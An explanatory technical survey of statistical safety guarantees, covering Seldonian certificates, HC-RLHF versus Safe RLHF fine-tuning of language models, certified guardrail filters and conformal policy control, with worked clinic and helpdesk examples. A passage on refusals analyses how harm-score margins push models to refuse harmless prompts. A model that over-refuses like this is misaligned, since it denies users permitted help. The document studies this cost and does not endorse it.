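One way to detect a bad prior is to calculate how likely the observed data were under it. Under the prior equivalent to 200 clean tests, three or more harms in 100 new tests would happen only 3.6% of the time, and 47 or more in the clinic's 1,000 cases about once in 6,600. The clinic would therefore have had clear evidence against that prior before using it to certify a policy with 47 harms. But the prior predicts 100 clean tests, so the company could not use this check to catch the case where it would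 issue a wrong certificate.

The company can instead calculate how often the Bayesian rule would certify a policy just over the limit, as in the last column of the first table. It can also recalculate the upper bound with the old tests at half weight, which raises the bound after 100 clean tests from 1.0% to 1.5%. If the policy is certified only when the old tests count at full weight, the company needs either evidence that those tests still apply or about 200 more new ones.

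An engineer can test a Gaussian process's bounds by holding back some measurements and counting how many fall inside. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) did this for several kernels on a simulated system. One family of smooth kernels predicted accurately, but its bounds contained only about 34% of the true values. A rougher kernel, Matérn-5/2, predicted less accurately but contained 74.5%, so choosing a kernel by accuracy alone would have given much less reliable bounds. Even this test doesn't cover every setting the robot may try next, because the held-back measurements come from settings it has already tried safely, and the next trial may be just outside them.

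## Fine-tuning a language model under a certified limit on harm

Unlike the performance of a robot's controller, the harmfulness of a chatbot's answer can't be measured directly. Developers therefore train a second model to score harm, and a certificate can cover only that learned score. Language models are otherwise easy to test, because a developer can run a new version on thousands of held-out prompts before any user sees it. The test needs no importance weights, and the data are easy to collect.

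### One score for helpfulness and one for harm

For a language model, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the whole answer. Developers commonly improve a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns a score r that fits their choices:

Pr(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

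Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

A single score for an answer mixes helpfulness with harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had crowdworkers judge the two qualities separately, then trained a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm. The method maximises the average reward while keeping the average harm score at or below zero. The paper first set this limit for every answer, then relaxed it to the average because the stricter version is hard to enforce in training. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, sets the weight of the harm score, rising while the average is above the limit and falling when it is below.

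After three rounds of Safe RLHF, people labelled 2.45% of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, as harmful, down from 53.08%. They also rated the new answers as much more helpful. But Safe RLHF computes no confidence bound, so a developer does not know how likely the finished model is to exceed the limit on harm when it answers new prompts.

### Training below the limit, then testing

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a certificate based on the Seldonian framework from the insulin experiment. Their method, HC-RLHF, follows the standard procedure, with prompts as the data. Training maximises the helpfulness score subject to a tightened limit:

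average harm score + K(δ) × S ≤ τ

where S is the standard deviation of the harm scores and τ is the user's limit. The safety test then applies a t-test to the harm scores of the trained model's answers to held-out prompts. If the model fails, the developer can keep the original one.

The tightening is

K(δ) = 4 × t_B/√B + 2 × t_m/√m

where B is the number of answers in a training batch, m is the number of test prompts, and t_B and t_m are the values from Student's t table for those sample sizes at δ. The batch term allows for the small sample from which each training step estimates harm. The test term predicts the margin in the final test. Both terms need inflating because training reuses the same prompts to compare many versions of the model. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because they gave a good balance of safety and helpfulness in practice.

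At δ = 0.1, with 4,000 test prompts and 128 answers per batch across four processors, the batch term is 0.46 and the test term is 0.04, so K is about 0.50. (If B counts only the 32 answers on each processor, K is 0.97.) The test needs a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so the training target is about 25 times as far below the limit as the test requires. A model that hit this target would pass practically every time, and a model that hit the target set by a K of about 0.06 would have a 99% chance of passing. Some extra margin is sensible because training only approximates its target and fresh prompts may turn out harder, but nearly all of K comes from the hand-set factor on the batch term.

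The tightened limit also changes which answers training works on hardest. The penalty for one more point of harm is

λ × ( 1 + K × (answer's harm score − average) / S )

With K = 0.5, the penalty for an answer two standard deviations above the average is twice the penalty for an average one.

### Thirty safe models and five limits

Chittepu and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with δ = 0.1 and a limit of 0. All 30 candidates passed the test and were within the limit on a large held-out set. By the zero-failure formula, the true failure rate is below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just inside the allowed 10%. Training never produced an unsafe candidate, so these trials can't be used to judge how well the test rejects one. The fallback rate was low, so any loss in performance here comes from training a more cautious model than necessary.

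In the next experiment they trained Llama 3.2-3B on 72,000 prompts, reserved 4,000 for the test and tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, which is unsurprising because it aims at the limit itself and leaves no room for error. Each result comes from a single run. The paper lists only whether each model met its limit. It does not report the helpfulness of the five models, which would have shown how much reward a stricter limit takes away.

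A language model also compared the two methods' answers. The paper calls this judge GPT-4, but its appendix specifies GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2-3B on 100 unseen prompts.

| Quality judged | HC-RLHF preferred | Tie | Safe RLHF preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

If the two models were equally good, a gap in helpfulness this large would occur about 1% of the time, and a gap in harmlessness this large about 6% of the time. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar. These figures account for chance variation in the choice of prompts but not in training, because the judge evaluated only one trained model from each method.

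### Did the certificate reduce helpfulness?

The certified model was more helpful, so at face value certification appears to have improved performance. A tighter limit cannot do that on its own, because every model that meets it also meets the ordinary limit. The best model under the ordinary limit must therefore score at least as well as the best model under the tighter one.

HC-RLHF also did better on the learned helpfulness score that both methods maximise. Where both answers were safe, it scored higher on 70% of prompts with Llama 3.2-3B and 92% with Qwen2.5-3B. The Safe RLHF models had therefore probably not reached the best result available to them. Both methods used the same reward and cost models, so the difference might come from the learning algorithm. HC-RLHF used RLOO, which judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt, while the Safe RLHF models appear to have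 used PPO, as in the original work. HC-RLHF as a whole worked better, but the comparison cannot separate any loss caused by its caution from the gain from better training.

An experiment to isolate the performance lost to the safety guarantee would change only δ and keep the prompts, scores and learning algorithm fixed. The table shows how the two margins would change with δ, given 128 answers per batch and 4,000 test prompts.

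| δ | Tightening in training, K | Margin in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 S | 0.020 S |
| 0.01 | 0.91 S | 0.037 S |
| 0.001 | 1.21 S | 0.049 S |

At δ = 0.5 the t values are zero, so the training limit is the same as in Safe RLHF and these runs can serve as the reference. Each setting would need several training runs because results vary by chance. For each run, the researchers would record the helpfulness score, human ratings of helpfulness, refusals of harmless requests and whether the model passed. If it failed, they would use the original model's results for that run. They would also have to drop any reference model that exceeds the limit on a very large set of prompts, since the performance price is a comparison of safe models only.

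A second set of runs would hold δ at 0.1 and lower the factors 4 and 2. Without these runs, a loss caused by the hand-set factors would look like an effect of the confidence level. The reward lost is roughly the multiplier λ times the margin, which gives a quick first estimate. By that estimate, the training target reduces reward by about 25 times as much as the test margin alone would.

### Refusals as the cost of caution

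The easiest way for a model to lower its harm score is to refuse. Dai and colleagues note that a refusal can count as safe without helping the user. Suppose S is 5 points and each refusal scores 10 points lower than the answer it replaces. If refusing were the only way to reduce harm, the training margin of 0.5 S would require the model to refuse another 25% of prompts, while the test margin of 0.02 S would require only 1%. Training can also make answers safer without refusals, so these figures are upper limits for this example.

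Chittepu and colleagues do not report a refusal rate. Their helpfulness comparison would penalise refusals to some extent, but 100 mixed prompts are a small sample for detecting a rise in refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### What the certificate covers

An HC-RLHF certificate at δ = 0.1 guarantees at most a 10% chance of deploying a model whose average learned harm score exceeds τ on prompts like those in training. This guarantee assumes that the average score is close to normally distributed.

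The limit on average harm permits some very harmful answers. If 95% of answers score −10 and 5% score +15, the average is −8.75, well within a limit of 0. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that, when harm is never negative, a limit on its average still allows a substantial share of answers to exceed a higher threshold. Here scores can be negative, so very safe answers can offset any number of harmful ones.

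The zero point is also arbitrary. The preference formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change the predicted preference. Dai and colleagues fixed the zero with an extra training term that pushes the scores of answers labelled harmful above zero and those of answers labelled harmless below it. Chittepu and colleagues left that term out, so their limits of 0 or −12 have no fixed meaning until someone checks the scores against labelled answers.

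Even with a fixed zero, the score can be wrong. The cost models of Dai and colleagues agreed with human safety labels on 95.6% of answers in the first round, but on only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that such a model reacted to keywords. It scored as unsafe both advice to call a locksmith and a refusal that described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical". They partly blame the comparisons. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so a safe answer that is slightly worse than the others can end up with an unsafe score.

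The cost model's false alarms reduce performance, because the language model has to avoid harmless answers to stay within the limit. Missed harms weaken the guarantee, and training makes them more common by favouring any answer with a low harm score, including those that score low by mistake. The held-out test uses the same cost model, so it misses the same harms however many prompts it has. Human labels would catch them. If people labelled the answers to 1,000 held-out prompts and found at most 38 harmful, the Clopper–Pearson test from the clinic example would certify a harm rate of at most 5%.

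The normal approximation is the easiest weakness to fix, by replacing the t-test with Hoeffding's test, which doesn't rely on it. If scores ran from −20 to 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the margin on 4,000 prompts would be 0.10 for the t-test and 0.68 for Hoeffding's. The training target is 2.5 points below the limit, so a model that reached it would pass either test. For scores with no fixed range, *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) suggests clipping them to a chosen range, but the certificate then covers the clipped score, which understates the most extreme harms.

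A change in prompts can break the guarantee without any change to the model. Suppose ordinary prompts produce an average harm score of −12 and manipulative ones +4. If 10% of prompts are manipulative, the average is −10.4, which meets a limit of −9. If their share rises to 25%, the average is −8, which exceeds the limit. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measured a similar effect for wrong answers. It took confidence thresholds chosen on one set of questions, with an error limit of 20%, and applied them to another set, where the error rate exceeded the limit by up to about 30 percentage points.

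### Newer methods and their reported costs

Most newer fine-tuning methods control harm without a held-out test. Pandit and colleagues call their method certifiable because of a theorem that, with a large enough fixed penalty, the best solution exceeds the harm limit by at most a chosen amount. The theorem assumes that training finds this solution, and it doesn't account for sampling error. Human raters preferred the method's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

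*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the fine-tuned model's whole distribution of harm scores, rather than just its average, with the starting model's. Models trained with its method, RAD, were less harmful than those trained with Safe RLHF and about as helpful. Entesari and Fazlyab aim to limit the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes a model noticeably worse to 5%, but they enforce this limit only on the training examples. A developer could certify the same limit with 95% confidence by testing the model on 700 new prompts and accepting it only if it got noticeably worse on at most 25.

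Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues provide a certificate that covers future updates. They compute a region of parameter values in which every model meets a performance limit, then pull any later update back into that region. They tested this on hate-speech and sentiment classifiers built on language-model embeddings, not on chatbots. The method limits how much a model can adapt. Its bounds loosen as networks get deeper, so the early layers of a large model may be almost unable to change.

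The clearest measurements of lost usefulness come from guardrails, filters that block dangerous inputs or outputs. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) searched for the best instructions to give a language model that acts as the filter, without changing the model's weights. The study used a Clopper–Pearson bound at δ = 0.10 to limit the share of attacks the filter misses, and measured the share of harmless inputs it lets through. Blocking a harmless input affects a user much as an unnecessary refusal does.

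One method, CPS, writes 20 sets of instructions in advance and tests them all with a union bound. The other, CRISP, keeps rewriting its instructions in response to test results and preserves the guarantee by revealing only limited information about the test data. The table shows results on fresh data for one set of attacks, with GPT-4o mini as the filter.

| Limit on missed attacks | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: harmless inputs passed | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: harmless inputs passed |
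|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |
| 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |

With CRISP, tightening the limit from 30% to 10% cut the share of harmless inputs passed by 28 percentage points. Most of that loss was avoidable, since CPS met the 10% limit while passing 84%. CRISP's instructions missed only 2% of attacks at that limit, so they were much stricter than necessary. But CPS certified nothing in four of the twelve combinations of filter model, attack set and limit, while CRISP certified something in all twelve. Jawad and colleagues kept δ at 0.10 throughout, so these figures show the performance lost to a lower harm limit and to the search, not to higher confidence.

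The extra strictness helped against persistent attackers, whom the certificate does not cover. When an attacker could try up to 100 variations of each attack, CRISP's strictest instructions missed at most 7% of attacks, while instructions from GEPA, a standard optimiser that does not limit missed attacks, missed 80%.

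## Promising safety on average instead: conformal policy control

The certificates so far limit how often a procedure deploys an unsafe policy. A developer can instead promise that harm stays within the limit on average. If risk means the average harm per case under the deployed policy, and α is the limit on it, the two promises are

high-probability: Pr( risk ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

average: E[ risk ] ≤ α

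where the randomness comes from the records the procedure happens to receive.

Suppose ten hospitals each use their own records to set up a policy, with a limit of 5% on the harm rate. Six end up with a true harm rate of 4% and four with 6%. The average is 4.8%, so a promise about the average holds even though four hospitals exceed the limit. A high-probability promise at δ = 0.05 would allow only about one hospital in twenty to exceed the limit, but it would not restrict by how much. If 95% of hospitals harmed exactly 5% of their patients and the rest harmed every patient, that promise would hold while the average harm rate was 9.75%.

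Neither guarantee implies the other, but the average one usually needs a much smaller margin. Data sets that lead to a policy slightly under the limit can offset those that lead to one slightly over it, so the procedure does not have to guard against each unlucky sample.

### One imaginary worst case

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple way to keep the average promise. It applies when a system has one setting that runs from cautious to bold, and a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any case. The user needs n past cases, called calibration data, and the largest possible loss, B. The rule is to choose the boldest setting for which

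(sum of the n losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B stands for the next case, whose loss nobody knows yet, so the rule assumes the worst.

Suppose a helpdesk program answers a request itself when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the request to a technician, who is always right. People have checked the program's answers to 1,000 past requests. The loss is 1 when a wrong answer reaches a customer and 0 otherwise, and the limit is a wrong answer on 5% of all requests.

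| Confidence required | Requests the program answers | Wrong answers | (Wrong answers + 1) / 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 52% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 38 | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 74% | 49 | 4.995% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 61 | 6.2% |

The rule picks 0.7. The Clopper–Pearson test at δ = 0.05 allows at most 38 errors in 1,000, so a high-probability certificate would require 0.8, leaving technicians to handle another 8% of requests. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses the average rule in a similar way to decide when a language model should hand over to a more cautious model or a human expert.

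The proof first assumes that the helpdesk knows the loss on the next request. It could then pick the boldest setting at which the 1,001 losses average at most 5%. If the requests come in random order, any of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the next one, so the expected loss on the next request is at most 5%. The real rule replaces the unknown loss with the largest possible one, which never makes the setting bolder. A more cautious setting never increases the loss, so the guarantee still holds.

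The formula does not include a confidence level. The imaginary case requires a margin of about 0.001 here, compared with 0.012 for the Clopper–Pearson test. Ten times as much data would divide the first margin by ten but the second by only about three. With no errors, the average rule needs 99 records to meet a limit of 1%, while a 95% certificate needs 299.

The method uses most of the permitted risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 4.8% for the helpdesk. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to use some of the rest.

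### Breaches that get smaller but not rarer

The rule is set so that the average error rate is almost exactly at the limit, so the true error rate exceeds the limit nearly half the time. The table shows this for the helpdesk, assuming it can set the confidence threshold to any value.

| Checked requests | Errors allowed, average rule | Errors allowed, 95% certificate | Chance that the average rule leaves the true rate above 5% | Chance that it is above 6% |
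|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 44% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 | 48% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 499 | 463 | 49% | under 0.1% |

More data makes the breaches smaller but not rarer. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the term "bad calibration" for a data set that leads to a result well short of the target, and notes that the average guarantee does not control how often this happens.

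Experiments show the same pattern. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a program that marks polyps in medical images, with a limit of 0.1 on the share of polyp pixels it misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114, so the share was above 0.1 in many individual splits.

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, measured what it takes to avoid such breaches. The task was to list the objects in a photograph while limiting the share of objects missed. A longer list is safer but less useful. They repeated the experiment on 10,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration photographs.

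| Method | Splits above the limit | Average length of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| High-probability rule with Hoeffding's bound | 0.0% | 3.57 |
| Snell and Griffiths' rule at 95% | 5.11% | 3.04 |

Their rule accounts for the range of risks compatible with the calibration data, whereas conformal risk control uses only the average of that range. Their rule made the lists 4% longer, while Hoeffding's bound made them 22% longer. Most of the extra length under Hoeffding's bound in this experiment therefore came from the looseness of the bound rather than from the high-probability guarantee itself.

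### Limiting how far a new policy can move

Conformal risk control cannot be applied directly to a choice between policies. Its proof requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any case, but whether a treatment harms a patient does not depend on which policy chose it. The total risk may also rise and fall as a policy becomes less cautious.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) put the setting on the policy. They start with a safe policy, whose risk is known to be within the limit, and an optimized policy, which any algorithm may have trained. The controlled policy gives each action a probability proportional to

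min( optimized probability, β × safe probability )

With a large β, the cap has no effect and the result is the optimized policy. With a very small β, the cap applies to every action and the result is the safe policy. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Start with a small β and work out the controlled policy.
2. Use importance sampling to reweight the safe policy's records, so that they represent the controlled policy.
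3. Add an imaginary case with the largest possible loss and the largest possible weight, and calculate the weighted average loss.
4. If the result is within the limit, raise β and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last β that passed.

Suppose the clinic's safe policy gives the ambitious treatment to 10% of patients and the optimized policy gives it to 80%. As before, the ambitious treatment has a reward of 1 and harms 9% of patients, the default has a reward of 0 and harms 1%, and the limit on harm is 5%. The clinic has 1,000 records from the safe policy. In a typical sample, 9 of the 100 patients given the ambitious treatment were harmed, as were 9 of the 900 given the default.

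| β | Share given the ambitious treatment | Weighted risk with the imaginary case | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 33% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 1.6 | 44% | 4.98% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 80% | 8.1% | 7.4% |

The clinic stops at about β = 1.6 and earns 0.44 per patient, compared with 0.5 for the best safe policy. A t-test on the same records at δ = 0.05 would allow the ambitious treatment for only about 31% of patients.

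By a rough calculation, averaged over the data sets the clinic might have received, the harm rate is about 4.9% and the reward about 0.49. Certification therefore sacrifices almost no reward, but part of that reward comes from unsafe deployments. In about 39% of data sets the clinic exceeds the 5% limit, and in roughly one in ten the cap has no effect and the clinic deploys the optimized policy, which harms 7.4% of patients.

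The imaginary case helps protect patients when records are scarce. When the clinic had given the ambitious treatment to only about ten patients in 1,000, a normal approximation often certified it for everyone. With conformal policy control, the imaginary patient would have a weight of 100 against a total of about 1,000 for the real ones. The weighted risk would then be 9% even if no real patient was harmed, so the clinic could not give the treatment to everyone.

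To use the controlled policy, the clinic does not have to calculate its probabilities in full. It draws a treatment from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability

min( 1, β × safe probability / optimized probability )

If it rejects the draw, it draws again. At β = 1.6, it accepts the ambitious treatment 20% of the time and always accepts the default. This gives the 44% in the table and takes an average of 2.8 draws per patient. This method, called rejection sampling, suits language models because it doesn't require listing every possible answer. The extra draws take computing time, but changing the limit does not require retraining the model.

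### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee is slightly weaker than the average promise:

E[ loss on the next case ] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here ε measures instability, the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration record replaces another. If that change is 1%, the clinic's guaranteed limit rises from 5% to 5.95%. The extra term disappears when the loss can only fall as the setting becomes more cautious, as *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves for ordinary conformal risk control. The cap on probabilities means a small change in β changes the policy only slightly, but users still have to estimate ε to know the exact limit.

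The theorem also assumes exact weights. When the records come from several rounds of changing policies, computing those weights requires summing over every possible order of the records, which is impractical. Prinster and colleagues treat the records as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. This introduces no error when all the records come from the safe policy. They also estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of proposed actions, so they could miss a rare action with a larger weight. The experiments therefore test an approximation to the procedure in the theorem.

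### Medical answers, active learning and sequence design

The medical experiment tested a more general version of conformal risk control, not policy control. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, answered medical questions, and another model split the answers into separate claims. A filter removed claims with low confidence scores, and the limit applied to the share of remaining claims that were false. Stricter filtering can increase this share. If an answer has three true claims and one false one, removing two true claims raises the false share from 25% to 50%. The new method therefore starts with the strictest filter, loosens it, and stops at the first failure.

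Prinster and colleagues tried 20 limits from 0.5% to 10%, each on 25 random splits of the data. At every limit, the average false share was at or below the limit. The method also kept at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee, and often many more. With roughly 3,400 calibration questions, the imaginary case takes up only about 0.03 percentage points of the limit. A guarantee at 95% confidence would need a margin of about 0.3 points at a limit of 1%, even with a simple normal approximation for yes-or-no losses. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged which claims were false, by comparing them with reference answers, so any errors in its judgement carry over to the guarantee.

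The active learning experiment did use policy control. A learner chose which records to label next to improve its predictions of a robot arm's position, the noise from an aircraft wing or people's use of medical care, and it preferred records it was uncertain about. The researchers marked unusual records as likely to be infeasible and capped the share of infeasible choices at 0.2. The controlled learner stayed at the limit while its prediction error fell, in some cases below the uncontrolled learner's. Infeasible records had noisier labels, so avoiding them also gave the learner better data.

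The sequence experiment imitated protein design. A small language model generated sequences of 32 symbols, and a test function scored them by how many hidden patterns they contained. Sequences with certain pairs of neighbouring symbols were infeasible, like proteins that a cell cannot produce, and received no useful score. The researchers improved the model over 20 rounds with a training method they chose because it often produces infeasible sequences.

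Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. With control, it followed the chosen limit, and limits above 0.6 led to slightly better sequences than no control. These limits are very loose, since they allow more than half of the proposals to fail. In another test, on a two-dimensional search problem with a limit of 0.4, the controlled search stayed well below the limit and found solutions at least as good as those from the uncontrolled search.

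### When a limit pays for itself

In these experiments, a violation also wasted a trial. Suppose a laboratory can test 1,000 sequences. If 80% are infeasible, it learns from 200, and if a limit reduces that share to 60%, it learns from 400. The limit then improves the result if each feasible sequence is still more than half as likely to lead to an improvement as before. A 20% limit would leave 800 useful trials, but it would also keep the sequences much closer to the safe policy, where large improvements are less likely. This tradeoff may explain why the reported gain came with loose limits.

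These gains are relative to an uncontrolled learner that was wasting trials. The performance price of certification is measured against the best safe policy, so the gains do not mean that this price was negative.

The gain does not carry over to tasks in which unsafe actions earn more reward. In the clinic, the ambitious treatment earns 1 even when it harms the patient, so using it less always lowers the reward. *CRAX* (2026), a set of test problems for safe reinforcement learning, includes tasks in which an unconstrained learner earns far more than any constrained method. Measuring rewards against that learner would make all the constrained methods look close to zero, so *CRAX* leaves it out when setting the reference level. The constrained method that learned fastest on average also broke the limit most during training on seven of eight tasks. On one task with a simulated humanoid, its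 average overshoot was larger than the whole permitted cost.

Before choosing a limit, a developer can compare the average reward of past actions that broke the limit with that of similar actions that did not. If the violations earned more, any effective limit will lower the reward, but otherwise a loose limit may not.

### Who can accept an average

A safety guarantee that holds on average suits an operator who repeats the procedure many times and bears the total loss. A laboratory that runs hundreds of design campaigns loses little if some of them waste slightly more trials than planned. An advertising company that calibrates a separate policy for each customer is in a similar position, although an individual customer might not be satisfied with a guarantee that holds only on average.

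An average guarantee suits a single hospital less well, because the hospital calibrates once and its patients are all affected by that calibration. Snell and Griffiths quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who imagined an astronaut about to leave for Mars. The astronaut cares whether this spacecraft will work and is little reassured by the average of an "imaginary population" of similar ones. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) also suggests that a high-probability limit may be more relevant in practice. The case for such a limit is strongest when harm is irreversible or when a regulator approves each product separately.

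Prinster and colleagues say their guarantee suits deciding whether a policy is safe across a population, but is less informative about a particular action for a particular person. An average harm rate of 5% could mean 1% for nine patients in ten and 41% for the tenth. The high-probability certificates in the earlier cases share this weakness because they also limit an average. Prinster and colleagues say that stronger guarantees are possible but need extra assumptions or more conservative bounds, and that the limit may need recalibrating if the population changes.

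For a yes-or-no loss like the helpdesk's, a stricter setting of the same rule is enough to give the stronger promise. If the helpdesk runs the average rule with a limit of 3.9% instead of 5%, it allows 38 errors in 1,000, the same number as the 95% certificate. The true error rate is then above 5% in only 4.3% of data sets, but the helpdesk sends another 8% of requests to technicians.
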